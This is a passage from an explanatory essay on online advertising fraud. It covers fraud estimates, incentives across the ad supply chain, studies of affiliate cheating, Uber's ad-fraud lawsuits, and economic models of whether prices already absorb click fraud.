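This fraud can be large. *The Devil is in the Details* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes 3ve, a network of 1.7 million infected computers and 10,000 fake websites that cost businesses $29 million before investigators dismantled it in 2018. It sent between 3 and 12 billion bid requests a day in the names of real publishers.

### Ads that open when a phone moves

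Sometimes the company that counts the clicks also earns money from them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Ad Networks Misbehave*, studied splash ads, which fill the screen while an app starts, on Android phones in China. An ad network, which places ads in many apps, gives each app's developer a package of code that displays the ad, determines what counts as an interaction, opens the advertiser's page and reports the interaction to the network. The network then charges the advertiser based on what its own code reported.

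Some splash ads open when the user shakes the phone. In a popular Wi-Fi app, the researchers found that code from Baidu's ad network responded to much weaker movements than a Chinese standard recommends, and that the network could change the threshold from its own servers. Ads opened when people walked with the phone in hand, and even when it lay on a table. The code reported these openings as valid engagement.

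This was hard to catch because the networks' code checked whether it was running on a real phone. The researchers built a simulated phone that copied a real one and gave it invented contacts, a history of installed apps and gentle movements. They tested it on 100 apps that people had already confirmed showed such ads. The simulated phone found 96 of them, but only 18 when the researchers left out the invented history. An auditor using the simpler version would have missed about four out of five cases and had no reason to suspect it.

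Wu and colleagues examined 31,823 apps and found the behavior in 1.7 to 5.0 percent of them, depending on the app store. They traced 100 cases by hand, and in every case the code came from an ad network, not the app's developer. These percentages are shares of apps, so the share of ad spending affected could be much larger or smaller, depending on how popular those apps are.

Advertisers had little evidence to dispute the charges, because the motion readings usually stayed on the phone and nobody kept them. One large advertiser did notice inconsistencies in its conversion figures, which record what people do after opening an ad. After the researchers investigated, two leading networks admitted the behavior. One refunded 4 million yuan (about $600,000), or 18 percent of the fees the advertiser had paid it over the period.

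Using the retailer's figures above, a sales experiment would need about 62 million people to detect an 18 percent loss. The advertiser presumably found the loss more easily because it had some of its own data on what happened after the click. The case is encouraging as well as worrying, because a firm can find out that a supplier is overcharging it without measuring the effect on sales.

Companies that found the problem did not always object. The behavior also affected the ads of Kuaishou, a video company, which acknowledged the impact but told the researchers that it was within an acceptable range.

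### Why estimates run from 0.1 percent to more than 20

Published estimates of fraud differ by a factor of 200 or more. The article from George Mason University puts fraud at more than 20 percent of global ad spending without naming a source. Papadogiannakis and colleagues repeat an estimate that fraud wastes one dollar in three, but they also value the online ad market at $500 billion and cite a forecast that fraud will grow to $100 billion, which would be only a fifth of that market.

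Pixalate classified 20 percent of web traffic, 41 percent of mobile app traffic and 26 percent of connected television traffic as invalid in the second quarter of 2026. For the same quarter, the ANA put invalid traffic at 0.1 percent of spending.

Pixalate and the ANA could both be right, because they looked at different ads. Pixalate's 80 billion impressions came mostly from open auctions. The ANA's benchmark for the third quarter of 2025 used data from 21 large advertisers, which put 82 percent of their spending through private deals. Advertisers and platforms also filter out many bots before anyone pays.

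Suppose that 20 of every 100 impressions offered in open auctions are invalid and that filters remove 19 of them. Of the 81 impressions left, one is invalid, or 1.2 percent. If an advertiser spends only 18 percent of its budget in open auctions and the rest on private deals with no bots, about 0.2 percent of its budget goes to invalid traffic.

The low figure, 0.1 percent, also has flaws. When the same verification firm checks for bots before and after the purchase, a bot that fools the first check will probably fool the second, so the figure partly reflects how often two similar checks disagree. The ANA also counts invalid traffic only among impressions it can match to a verification firm's records. In the third quarter of 2025, the matched impressions had an average CPM of $5.74, compared with $8.10 for all impressions, so the unmatched ones must have averaged more than $8.10 and may have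 differed in quality too.

The disagreement is widest for connected television. In the ANA's data for that quarter, the median advertiser lost 0.01 percent of its connected-TV spending to invalid traffic. Yet most televisions can't run the code that verification firms use on websites, and streaming services often insert the ads into the video before sending it. A quarter of the advertisers could not measure between 17 and 56 percent of their spending there. The ANA writes that marketers have accepted the gaps "because they trust the environment's quality".

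Non-measurable impressions also leave a lot of room for error in the overall figure. In the second quarter of 2026, they made up 22.7 percent of spending among the worse-performing half of advertisers. If one in 20 of those dollars went to bots, bots would cost these advertisers more than ten times the 0.1 percent that the ANA reported for the market.

Estimates of fraud also depend on how it is defined. The ANA's 2023 deductions for poor or unmeasured impressions came to 35 percent of spending, and counting all of that as fraud gives a figure many times higher than counting only invalid traffic.

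Findings also depend on how many websites researchers check. Papadogiannakis and colleagues studied websites that share a seller's account number, a practice that lets a disreputable site collect money under a respectable site's name. They checked about seven million websites, and the average group of sites sharing a number was 15 times larger than in an earlier, smaller study.

The organizations that publish these figures have something to gain from them. Pixalate sells protection against fraud, so a high fraud rate helps its business, and it describes its figures as opinions that are "neither facts nor guarantees". The ANA uses its benchmark to recruit advertisers and benefits from showing that participants improve. Ad networks take a share of the revenue from fraudulent traffic, as the George Mason article points out, which gives them a reason to find little of it. These incentives may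 influence which traffic an organization counts, though they don't prove that any figure is wrong.

| Estimate | What it can support | What it can't support |
|---|---|---|
| More than 20 percent of global spending (George Mason University) | That some people who follow the industry consider fraud a large problem | Any calculation, since it has no stated source |
| 20 percent of web traffic (Pixalate) | A warning to advertisers that buy in open auctions without good filters | The share of a careful advertiser's budget that bots take |
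| 0.1 percent of spending (ANA) | That large advertisers can keep the bots they are able to detect close to zero | The number of undetected bots, or the losses of ordinary advertisers |
| 35 percent of spending (ANA, 2023) | How much money bought impressions of low or unknown value | A rate of fraud |

### Is advertising a credence good?

Economists call something a credence good if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. For example, a patient who recovers after an operation may never learn whether the operation was necessary. Buyers of credence goods depend on trust, reputation or someone else's inspection, and sellers can overcharge them for a long time.

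Lewis and Rao compare advertising with management consulting and vitamins, whose effects are also hard to measure. They cite a trial in which 39,876 healthy women took either vitamin E or a placebo for years. The results were consistent with anything from 23 percent fewer heart attacks to 18 percent more. A person who takes vitamins at home learns even less about their effects, because there is no placebo group for comparison.

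If advertising is a credence good, mistaken beliefs about it should survive, because poor results don't correct them. Similar companies might then spend very different amounts on it, and Lewis and Rao found several that did. The online broker E*Trade spent 12.6 percent of its revenue on advertising and TD Ameritrade about 1.8 percent, although they had similar businesses and reported the same gross margin. Lewis and Rao say this is not conclusive, and the brokers may have had different strategies. Still, it is hard to see how both could have been spending close to the best amount.

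Advertising fits the definition only in part. A dishonest mechanic knows that the car didn't need the repair, but an honest publisher usually knows no more than the advertiser about whether an ad persuaded anyone. An advertiser can also check much of what it buys, including the websites and, with the right records, the fees.

Even after the ads have run, advertisers still find it hard to judge whether the ads changed anyone's mind and whether the best-disguised visitors were people. The idea of a credence good therefore helps explain why sales figures did not reveal the bots, but it does not explain why advertisers did not open lists of 44,000 websites.

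### Cheaper experiments

Lewis and Rao's experiments took place between 2007 and 2011, and testing has become cheaper since. Advertisers often had to buy ads for a charity and show them to the control group to learn who in that group would have seen the real ad. With a newer method called ghost ads, the platform instead records each time it would have shown the ad to someone in the control group. According to Gordon and colleagues, this cut the cost of experiments at Google by an order of magnitude, and one analysis covers 432 experiments that used it. Researchers can also adjust for what each person bought before the campaign. This can remove up to half of the variation in purchases, which makes the results as precise as doubling the number of people would.

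These improvements would have let some large advertisers notice the loss of a fifth. The retailer in the example could randomly assign people to see its ads on its usual websites or on a reviewed list of sites, and spend $0.14 per person in both groups. If it halved the variation, it would need 25 million people instead of 50 million. Both groups would see real ads, so ghost ads wouldn't help, and the test would use $3.5 million of advertising.

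The average advertiser in the ANA's 2023 study spent $5.9 million in five months and could have run this test with about 60 percent of its budget. This would not have been extra spending, since it would have bought the ads anyway. But it would have had to connect each person's ads to that person's purchases, which many advertisers can't do, and it would probably have missed a loss of a tenth. Lewis, Rao and Reiley, in *Measuring the Effects of Advertising*, think that no amount of data could answer some questions about advertising.

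Cheaper tests help only the firms that run them. In 2020, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and other platforms already offered tools for experiments, usually free, but Gordon and colleagues wrote that most firms either did not or could not use such methods. Use has probably grown since as the tools have improved.

Publicity alone did little to encourage advertisers to run experiments. After news spread that eBay's experiments had found little effect from its paid search ads, 11 percent of the online retailers in a similar position stopped buying ads on Bing searches for their own names. Retailers did not start experimenting more, so those that stopped had apparently relied on eBay's result without testing their own ads.

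## Who was responsible for noticing the losses

The losses rarely showed up in sales figures, so somebody had to look for them. Several departments and companies handled the money on its way from the advertiser to the website, and each saw a different part of the evidence.

### What each party could see

| Who | What they can see | What they gain from more volume | What they risk by reporting a problem |
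|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing manager | Summary reports, and a list of websites on request | Better-looking results and perhaps a larger budget | Questions about money already spent |
| Finance and procurement | Invoices, budgets and prices | Little, though procurement gets credit for low prices | A dispute with marketing that they can't settle with evidence |
| Agency | Reports on all its clients' campaigns | Commission, if it charges a share of spending | Losing the client for whom it bought the ads |
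| Buying platform | Its own bids, the prices and the websites | A percentage of spending | Lower spending, or a client who leaves |
| Selling platform | The traffic each publisher sends, including the devices | A cut of each sale | Losing the publisher to a rival platform |
| Publisher | Where its visitors come from and what it paid for them | Advertising revenue | Its own income, and demands for refunds |
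| Fraud-detection firm | Traffic on pages that run its code | More traffic to check | Accusing real visitors, or teaching criminals how it catches them |

Suppose an advertiser spends $1 million a year on worthless websites. At the average rates in PwC's British study, the agency earns about $70,000 of that, the buying platform $80,000, the selling platform $80,000 and the websites $510,000. If the advertiser finds out and cancels the spending, they all lose that income. If it moves the $1 million to better websites, the agency and the buying platform earn as much as before, so they have no financial reason to prefer the bad websites. But they do have reason to fear that a client who hears about the waste will spend less or ask who chose the websites. An agency on a fixed fee doesn't lose income when spending falls, but it isn't paid extra to investigate either.

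Agencies had good reason to want less fraud, but also good reason not to tell clients about it. In a survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, 69 percent of agency professionals called fraud the leading threat to digital ad budgets in 2019. Vidakovic argues in *Why Programmatic Advertising Fraud Exists* that agencies and platforms feel no urgency because they earn as much from a fraudulent impression as from a real one, but this is too simple an account of agencies.

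In Digiday's *The perverse incentives that underpin ad fraud*, from the early years of automated buying, a former publishing executive described knowingly buying fake visitors and selling ads shown to them. A large selling platform asked him why almost all his visitors used the same operating system and why most of their browsers sent identical identifying information. He had no answer, and he took the question as a hint that the platform knew the visitors were fake. He is one anonymous source with a reason to spread the blame, but his story shows that the platform had better evidence than advertisers did. It could see that the visitors were suspiciously alike, while an advertiser would have seen only a few of them, mixed in with visitors to thousands of other sites.

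The buying platform would have found that the ads met the advertiser's instructions on price and visibility. The agency would have reported that the campaign hit its targets, the marketing manager would have passed the report on, and the finance department would have confirmed that the invoices matched the budget. Only the publisher had to lie. Nobody was responsible for adding up the total loss, so everyone else could do a defensible job without doing it.

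### Inside the advertiser

A marketing manager who finds waste has to explain why the company paid for it. The same manager may have hired the agency, approved the targets and presented last year's figures as a success. The finance department may also conclude that marketing can manage with a smaller budget.

Removing junk sites can also make a campaign's figures look worse. Suppose a manager has to keep the average cost per thousand impressions (CPM) at or below $5. Four fifths of the impressions cost $5.25 per thousand, and the rest run on junk sites for $4, so the average is $5. Without the junk sites it rises to $5.25, and the manager misses the target even though the ads run on better sites. John Battelle, who led an industry task force on fake traffic, told Digiday that buyers had privately admitted knowing about the fraud and had said their campaign performance fell when they cut it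 out.

Bonuses can have the same effect. Edelman and Brandi (2015), in *Risk, Information, and Incentives in Online Affiliate Marketing*, studied programs that pay websites a commission for bringing in customers. They give the example of a manager who receives $10,000 if the program grows by 10 percent in a year. If that manager expelled cheats who accounted for 5 percent of the program, the rest would have to grow by almost 16 percent for the manager to earn the bonus. More often, they write, the incentive is implicit, because employers expect to pay more to someone who runs a larger program.

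Finance and procurement departments don't have these reasons to protect past purchases, but they can make the problem worse. Gordon and colleagues note that many finance executives expect marketers to measure the return on advertising, which is often impossible. A marketer under that pressure may advertise to people who have already visited the company's website, because ads shown to likely buyers appear to work. Procurement staff sometimes hire the agency that bids the lowest price in an auction. That agency may provide poorer service, and it has little money left to pay someone to check the websites where the ads run.

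Many advertisers also ask their agencies to evaluate themselves, according to Gordon and colleagues. An agency would then have to report its own mistakes, and it may have other conflicts of interest, such as rebates from the companies it buys from. Managers sometimes also find outsiders useful because they can blame a consultant for poor results.

These motives are plausible, but the evidence for them is mostly remarks by people in the industry and descriptions of how companies pay their staff. It doesn't show how often a manager found waste and kept quiet. Marketers were generally unhappy with digital media. In another survey that Gordon and colleagues cite, 95 percent of marketing executives said digital media had to become more reliable, while 21 percent said they had cut spending because of questionable reporting.

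### Employees or outside specialists?

An advertiser that distrusts its suppliers can have its own employees police them, or hire specialists who know more about fraud. Edelman and Brandi compared these choices in affiliate marketing, where a website (the affiliate) earns a commission if a visitor clicks its link to a merchant and then buys something. Dishonest affiliates found ways to collect commissions on sales that would have happened without them, although merchants considered the arrangement safe because they paid only for sales.

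Edelman and Brandi looked for four such practices. In cookie stuffing, a web page secretly places a file on the visitor's computer that marks the visitor as the affiliate's referral. If the visitor buys from the merchant within a set period, often 7 to 30 days, the affiliate gets a commission. Adware detects when someone is visiting a merchant's site and sends the person through an affiliate's link. Both practices clearly break the industry's rules. Typosquatters register misspellings of a merchant's web address and forward people who mistype it. "Loyalty" software promises shoppers rebates and claims commissions on their purchases, sometimes for shoppers who never signed up. Practitioners disagree about whether these last two are acceptable, though Edelman and Brandi believe both cost merchants money and bring them nothing in return.

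A merchant could assign its affiliate program to its own staff, a specialist management firm, or the affiliate network that already tracked its sales. The networks had the best information, since they could see each affiliate's activity across all their merchants, but they also had the worst incentives. In Edelman and Brandi's example, a specialist that charges 20 percent of spending earns 20 cents from each extra dollar a merchant spends. A network that charges the same 20 percent for management, plus 30 percent for tracking, earns 50 cents.

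In February and March 2012, the researchers' software loaded more than two million web pages in simulated browsers and found 18,264 instances of cheating in a search covering 4,523 merchants. The researchers used the contact address each merchant gave affiliates to work out who managed its program. They then compared the rates of cheating under different managers, allowing for factors such as the merchant's popularity and type of business.

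The table converts their estimates into percentages, in the way one normally reads the kind of statistical model they used.

| Practice | Network in charge, compared with employees | Specialist firm in charge, compared with employees |
|---|---|---|
| Adware (clear violation) | 31% less | No clear difference |
| Cookie stuffing (clear violation) | No clear difference | 44% less |
| Typosquatting (disputed) | 40% more | No clear difference |
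| Loyalty software (disputed) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Edelman and Brandi conclude that outsiders are better at enforcing clear rules and employees are better at excluding disputed practices. The evidence for the second claim is stronger. When they combined the two clear violations and controlled for differences between merchants, the networks' advantage was no longer statistically significant. The employees' advantage over networks comes entirely from typosquatting, which made up about four fifths of what the software found. Some managers think typosquatting brings in customers who would otherwise get lost, so a network that allowed it may have done so deliberately.

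The study has other limits. The researchers could not tell who managed 38 percent of the programs, and they estimate that their brief searches found at most a tenth of the cheating. They counted instances of cheating rather than the money involved, because networks keep affiliates' earnings confidential. Merchants also chose their own managers, so unmeasured differences between merchants could explain part of the result. Few merchants seem to have had fraud in mind when they chose, though, and one large network's flyer for its management service didn't mention keeping out unwanted affiliates.

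Still, the pattern fits automated ad buying. Invalid traffic resembles the clear violations because industry rules define it and specialist firms look for it. The ANA's advertisers had little of it left after filtering. Made-for-advertising sites resemble typosquatting because they break no obvious rule, and someone has to decide whether they serve the advertiser's interest. An outside company paid a percentage of spending is a poor choice to make that decision.

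Many large advertisers brought some of the work in-house. Gordon and colleagues cite an ANA survey in which 78 percent of respondents had an in-house agency in 2018, up from 42 percent in 2008. Nine in ten of those with an in-house agency still used outside agencies.

### Getting the records

Employees with the right incentives still need evidence, and other companies hold much of it. An advertiser may have a contract with its agency but none with the selling platforms that handle its ads, so it can't simply demand their log-level data.

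ISBA's *Programmatic Supply Chain Transparency Study* (2020), which left 15 percent of spending unexplained, shows how hard it was to get these records even when both the advertisers and the publishers wanted to share them. The 15 advertisers reached the 12 publishers through 290 combinations of companies. PwC sometimes needed approval from four parties to get a single set of data on one part of one chain. Some selling platforms would release a publisher's data only with a buying platform's permission. Problems with permissions and mismatched files delayed the study by nine months.

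The unexplained share averaged 15 percent but ranged from nothing to 86 percent across individual supply chains, with most between 2 and 23 percent. Selling platforms' fees averaged about 14 percent of publishers' revenue in the data but about 12 percent in the contracts, a gap that later corrections might have closed. Some participants seemed not to know that they were paying one of the fees on the publishers' side.

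Sam Tomlinson, the PwC partner who led the study, wrote in PwC's *Where does your online advertising spend really go?* that the real story was the difficulty of getting usable data, although most coverage focused on the missing money. The repeat study, in which the unexplained share fell to 3 percent, supports his view. Mi3, an Australian trade publication, attributes the better matching to standardized data, easier access to log files and clearer contracts, but it also reports that critics complained that 96 percent of impressions still could not be matched from end to end. That figure is hard to reconcile with MediaPost's match rate of 58 percent, unless the two start from different totals. Either way, the 3 percent describes only the impressions PwC could trace.

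Companies could therefore block an investigation without hiding anything. An employee took less risk by refusing to release a file than by releasing it without permission.

### Uber turns off $100 million

Uber did obtain its log files, but only after a political dispute over where its ads ran. In early 2017, the campaign group Sleeping Giants kept pointing out that the company's ads were running on the right-wing website Breitbart. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, complained to Kevin Frisch, who ran advertising to attract new riders. Frisch replied that Uber had already canceled those ads, yet they kept appearing.

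Frisch gave the fullest account of what followed in a podcast interview, which Birmingham retells in *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*. Frisch assumed that some ad networks were ignoring Uber's list of forbidden sites, so he cut off every network that might have a connection to Breitbart. These networks accounted for about 10 percent of a yearly budget of nearly $150 million. The decision was unpopular because a boycott had just cost Uber many riders, but the number of new riders didn't fall.

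Frisch then had his analysts look through the logs. They found apps with about 1,000 monthly users that had supposedly led tens of thousands of people to install Uber. (Frisch gave different figures at different points and said one was probably an exaggeration.) He said Uber eventually turned off $100 million of the $150 million and "basically saw no change" in installations by riders.

Uber paid only when a new rider took a first trip and thought this protected it, but Frisch explained how a network could get around the rule. A phone owner installs a free app that promises to save battery power. Later, without having seen any ad, the owner starts typing "Uber" into the app store. The battery app detects this and sends a fake click on an Uber ad. The owner installs Uber and takes a ride, and the network asks for perhaps $20 for finding a new customer. Because the rider and the ride are both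 real, a check for bots would not detect the fraud.

Uber gave a similar account in a later lawsuit. According to AdExchanger's *Is Uber’s New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?*, the company said it had suspended the campaign in March 2017 and seen no substantial drop in installations. Installations that Uber couldn't trace to any ad rose by almost exactly as much as those credited to mobile ads fell. Both accounts come from Uber's side, so neither independently confirms the other.

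The comparison was also not an experiment, so a recovery in new riders after the boycott could have hidden a real loss when the ads stopped. But that recovery would have had to match the lost installations almost exactly, so it is unlikely to explain the whole result. A stronger objection is that the $100 million measures ads that did nothing, and some of those may not have been fraudulent, because an honest network can also get credit for a customer who would have come anyway.

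Uber had other chances to notice. It later said that an internal team had been monitoring the networks. Reed Smith, its law firm, writes that an employee raised serious concerns in 2016 about one of them, Phunware. Frisch advised other marketers to look for fraud themselves, because their agencies wouldn't and "even the folks on your team won't do it."

### How the lawsuits ended

Uber first sued its agency, Fetch, in September 2017. Fetch had both bought the ads and monitored their performance, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch over alleged ad fraud*. Fetch had received $82.5 million since 2015, and Uber wanted at least $40 million back. Fetch denied the claims. It said that Uber had raised fraud only after months of not paying its bills, and that Fetch had advised Uber on how to reduce fraud, according to PYMNTS's *Uber Sues Fetch Media For Fraudulent Ads*.

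Uber dropped the federal case that December and said it would continue in state court, The National reported. Fetch sued over its unpaid invoices, but a federal judge put that case on hold because it duplicated the state one, according to Courthouse News' *More Uber Disputes*. Uber withdrew its complaint in late 2018, so its accusations against Fetch never went to trial. It is unclear how the dispute over the invoices ended.

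Phunware sued Uber in 2017 over $3 million in unpaid invoices, and Uber responded with a claim for up to $17 million. According to AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*, Phunware allegedly used a program that replaced the names of forbidden sites with random names from a list of respectable apps. In one instance, Uber said, Phunware reported clicks from a pornographic search engine as clicks from the game Temple Run 2. An employee allegedly told the chief executive that it was time to stop, and he replied that stopping "would be professional suicide."

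The court never tried these claims. Reed Smith writes that Phunware had destroyed evidence, including a whistleblower's files and the logs of where Uber's ads had run. As a penalty, the court dismissed Phunware's case and entered a default judgment for Uber, which therefore did not have to prove fraud. The two companies then settled. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021), a notice to investors, reports a $6 million payment to Uber, including $1.5 million covered by an insurer, and states that both sides denied wrongdoing. Phunware paid the last installment in September 2021, more than four years after Uber had stopped the ads.

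In June 2019 Uber also sued five ad networks that had received $70 million through Fetch, along with 100 companies it couldn't yet name. Uber's evidence included a report from one network, YouAppi, of 55,430 daily clicks on Uber's ads in a flashlight app that had only 54,735 daily users. The parent company of another network, Taptica, settled for $1.7 million, with no court finding of wrongdoing (Bhunjun, 2020, *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit*). YouAppi contested the case, which had a trial date in May 2021. The outcomes for YouAppi and the remaining networks are unclear.

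The two settlements with known amounts total $7.7 million. Uber presumably also kept some money by not paying invoices, including the $3 million that Phunware demanded. An advertiser that still owes its suppliers money is in a stronger position than one that has already paid.

### Refunds and prison sentences

Uber could afford years of litigation, but most advertisers had to rely on whatever refunds their suppliers offered. In 2017 Google agreed to compensate advertisers whose ads had run on sites with invalid traffic. MarTech's *Class-action lawsuit accuses Google of improperly withholding refunds for ad fraud* explains that Google promised to return only its own platform fee, typically 7 to 10 percent of what the advertiser had spent.

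An advertising company called AdTrader then accused Google of withholding even those refunds. Gordon and colleagues write that internal messages filed as evidence in a 2017 lawsuit indicated that Google had taken money back from publishers but had no system for returning it to advertisers. They add that Google's contracts didn't oblige it to pay refunds for fraud. The messages are not a court's finding, but if they are accurate, Google had identified the bad traffic and recovered the money without passing it on to advertisers.

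Google agreed to pay $7 million to settle advertisers' class action over refunds for invalid clicks. Estimates of the damage had ranged from $2.7 million to $111 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google to Pay $7 Million in False Ad Clicks Class Action* (2022), and advertisers had to file a claim to get their share. Bloomberg Law's *Google’s $7 Million Invalid Ad Click Settlement Gets Final Nod* (2022) reports an average award of $430.

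Larger settlements didn't necessarily return a larger share of the losses. In a separate case about overcharging, Google agreed to pay $100 million, or 13.9 to 18.8 percent of what advertisers said they had lost. Courthouse News reported that the advertisers' lawyers had worked an estimated 34,000 hours and asked for a third of the money. If the court approved that fee, the advertisers would recover roughly 9 to 13 percent of their claimed losses.

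Criminal prosecution was rare, but some affiliates did go to prison, so Vidakovic's claim that "nobody is going to jail for ad fraud" is wrong if it includes them. Edelman and Brandi describe the cases of Shawn Hogan and Brian Dunning, eBay's two highest-paid affiliates, who together collected about $21 million, largely through cookie stuffing. According to the indictments, both avoided placing cookies on computers in areas where they thought eBay's investigators worked. Hogan received five months in prison and a $25,000 fine in 2014, and Dunning received 15 months. Two brothers who collected about $1.1 million in rebates on Nordstrom orders they knew the store would cancel received 24 months each and had to repay the money.

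In 2018, US prosecutors charged eight people over the 3ve network of infected computers. Gordon and colleagues call these the first charges for advertising fraud, so they evidently don't count the affiliate cases against Hogan and Dunning, who were indicted about eight years earlier. The gap suggests that someone faking impressions in those years had little reason to fear arrest.

Merchants have good reason not to sue when they expect to recover little. Edelman and Brandi found that merchants who went to court mostly recovered the commissions they had paid, but apparently not the cost of lawyers and technical experts. Those merchants had also identified the culprit and expected to recover enough to justify a lawsuit. Edelman and Brandi knew of hundreds of cases in which merchants had instead accepted the fraud as "unavoidable."

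But refunds are only part of what an advertiser gains by looking:

value of looking = past losses recovered + future losses avoided − cost of looking

Uber gained far more from turning off the ads, which saved $100 million a year, than from the known settlements, which brought in $7.7 million once. A company that loses $10,000 a year to bad websites might get $1,000 back from a platform, which would hardly cover the cost of finding those websites. But it would save $10,000 every year if it stopped buying from them, or less if it moved the money to new websites that were just as bad.

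Eric Seufert, who edits the trade publication Mobile Dev Memo, told AdExchanger that ad networks could improve their traffic very quickly once a customer complained about fraud. He took this as a sign that they had known about the problem. According to AdExchanger, the advertiser usually left and asked for its money back, and the network moved on to a less experienced customer. An advertiser that had solved its own problem gained nothing by warning that customer, and if it spoke publicly it would have to admit how long it had been paying for fraudulent traffic.

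## Whether fraud was already reflected in the price

Advertisers who kept paying for ads shown to bots may have lost less than the fraud figures suggest. If buyers know that a fifth of the impressions they buy are fake, they can offer a fifth less per impression and lose nothing. This is the strongest argument that tolerating fraud was rational, because it holds even if nobody can tell which impressions are fake.

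Suppose an advertiser values a thousand views by people at $10. If 20 percent of impressions go to bots, a thousand impressions contain only 800 such views, so the advertiser bids $8. If it pays that price, it gets 800 people for $8, which is still $10 per thousand. In general,

bid = value of a thousand human views × (1 − expected share of bots)

price per thousand people = price paid ÷ (1 − actual share of bots)

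Bots don't cause an advertiser to overpay as long as the share of bots it expects equals the actual share. The advertiser doesn't have to count them. If it knows that a thousand impressions bring in $8 of profit on average before ad costs, it should bid up to $8, whether the impressions that earn nothing went to bots or to bored readers.

If prices already reflect fraud, honest publishers bear its cost instead of advertisers. Leaving fees aside, a publisher with a thousand human visitors earns $8 instead of $10, and the other $2 goes to whoever runs the bots. This would explain why advertisers didn't bother with human review, since they would have to pay for it but would not be the ones losing money.

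Even so, a careful advertiser could profit from checking sites for bots. The $8 price reflects average traffic. An advertiser that found websites where bots made up only 5 percent of traffic, and bought ads there at that price, would pay $8.42 per thousand people, about 16 percent less than its rivals, at least until they found the same sites.

### Google and "let it happen"

At a Stanford event in March 2006, someone asked Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, whether click fraud had an economic solution as well as a technical one. Click fraud means clicking on ads to run up a rival's bill or to earn money for the website that shows them. Schmidt said that if fraud were rampant and Google did nothing about it, advertisers would eventually notice the bad clicks and pay less, so the perfect economic solution was "to let it happen."

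A ZDNet post on July 9 brought the remark to a wider audience, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Is Click Fraud Actually Good For Google?* (2006). Five days later, Ghosemajumder (2006) replied for Google in *"Let click fraud happen"?* that the post had ignored the context, because Schmidt had been speaking hypothetically and had gone on to call click fraud "a bad thing" that Google tries to detect and eliminate. Search Engine Watch checked the recording, and the transcript in its article *Google* (2006) supports Google on this point. Donna Bogatin, who wrote the ZDNet post, disputed the criticism.

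The quotation was therefore misleading about Google's policy, but the economic argument doesn't depend on that policy. Schmidt also named the argument's main weakness when he said that fraud creates problems "before the advertiser sees it". An online shop may notice fraud fairly soon because it can see how many of its clicks lead to a purchase, but an advertiser that pays to show display ads may never notice it, for the reasons Lewis and Rao found.

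The size of an advertiser's losses to fraud doesn't show whether it had already lowered its bids to compensate, though some critics argued as if it did. Kalsey (2006), in *Click Fraud corrections*, passes on the objection that if eBay spent $90 million a quarter on Google ads and 15 percent went to fraud, it would lose $13.5 million, which is too much to write off as a cost of doing business. But if eBay had already cut its bids by 15 percent, its $90 million would be buying as many real visitors as it would without fraud.

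Later that month, Google began showing advertisers how many invalid clicks it had caught (Ghosemajumder, 2006, *Estimating invalid clicks*). Google had filtered out almost all of these before charging for them. To adjust a bid, an advertiser needs to know how many of the clicks it paid for were fake, and Google didn't know that either. In August, Schmidt said Google had the problem under control "to the degree that our systems can detect it" (Bryant, 2006, *Google to Eventually Disclose More Click Fraud Data*).

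### Wilbur and Zhu's auction

*Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) uses a mathematical model to find when fraud would leave everyone's finances unchanged. In the model, two advertisers bid for one ad slot on a search engine. The higher bidder wins and pays the amount of the lower bid for each click, up to a number of clicks it sets in advance. When it reaches that limit, its rival takes over the slot at a price the model sets to zero.

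Suppose 1,000 real customers will click, and the slot is worth $1,000 to the lower bidder for the whole period. Without fraud, that advertiser bids $1.00 per click, and the winner pays that price for each click, or $1,000 in total. Now suppose everyone knows there will also be 250 fake clicks. The slot is still worth $1,000 to the lower bidder, but it would have to pay for 1,250 clicks, so it bids $0.80. The winner pays 1,250 × $0.80, which is again $1,000. The same advertiser wins and the search engine takes in the same amount, although it may have to pass more of the money to the websites that produced the fake clicks.

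This result changes when advertisers know only the odds of fraud. Suppose three periods out of four have no fake clicks and the fourth has 1,000, so the average is still 250 per period. The table applies the model's rules to these invented numbers.

| Fake clicks | Value of the slot to the two advertisers | Price per click | Average revenue of the search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 and $1,000 | $1.00 | $1,000 |
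| Always 250 | $3,000 and $1,000 | $0.80 | $1,000 |
| Usually none, sometimes 1,000 | $1,000 and $1,000 | $0.75 | $750 |
| Usually none, sometimes 1,000 | $3,000 and $1,000 | $0.875 | $1,094 |

When the slot is worth $1,000 to both advertisers, the winner protects itself by paying for no more than 1,000 clicks. In a bad period, half of those clicks are fake, so the winner reaches only 500 customers before its rival takes over the slot and gets the other 500 for nothing. Both advertisers bid less because the loser may get these free customers. The search engine's revenue falls by a quarter, which gives it a good reason to fight fraud.

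A winner that values the slot at $3,000 sets no limit, because each click brings it $1.50 even in a bad period. Its rival bids $0.875, which it can afford only because it would have stopped at 1,000 clicks. The winner pays $0.875 for every click, real or fake, and the search engine earns an average of $94 more than it would without fraud.

Wilbur and Zhu expect strong competition for general search terms and weaker competition for brand names, where one advertiser often has much more to gain than the others. A search engine might therefore police brand-name searches less strictly. They had no data showing that any search engine did this. Google's finance chief, whom they quote, said in 2005 that click fraud potentially "threatens our business model", so the company evidently didn't expect to profit from it overall.

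They also found that a spending limit can attract a different kind of fraud, because a rival can click on the winner's ad until the limit is reached and then take over the slot.

Websites also have little reason to avoid click fraud. A site that fakes clicks collects its share of the revenue from each one, while the resulting fall in bids affects every site that shows the same ads. Wilbur and Zhu suggest letting advertisers bid separately for each website, so that a site with many fake clicks would attract lower bids. They also recommend a neutral auditor, because a search engine that explained its detection methods to advertisers would also reveal them to fraudsters.

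### When buyers guess wrong

Even in the uncertain version of the model, both advertisers know the true odds of fraud. Real advertisers knew much less. In a 2006 survey of search advertising agencies that Wilbur and Zhu cite, 38 percent didn't know whether they had been victims of click fraud.

A buyer who values a thousand human views at $10 and expects 5 percent of views to come from bots bids $9.50 per thousand views. If the true share is 30 percent, the buyer gets only 700 human views for that price. It therefore pays $13.57 per thousand human views, 36 percent more than it values them.

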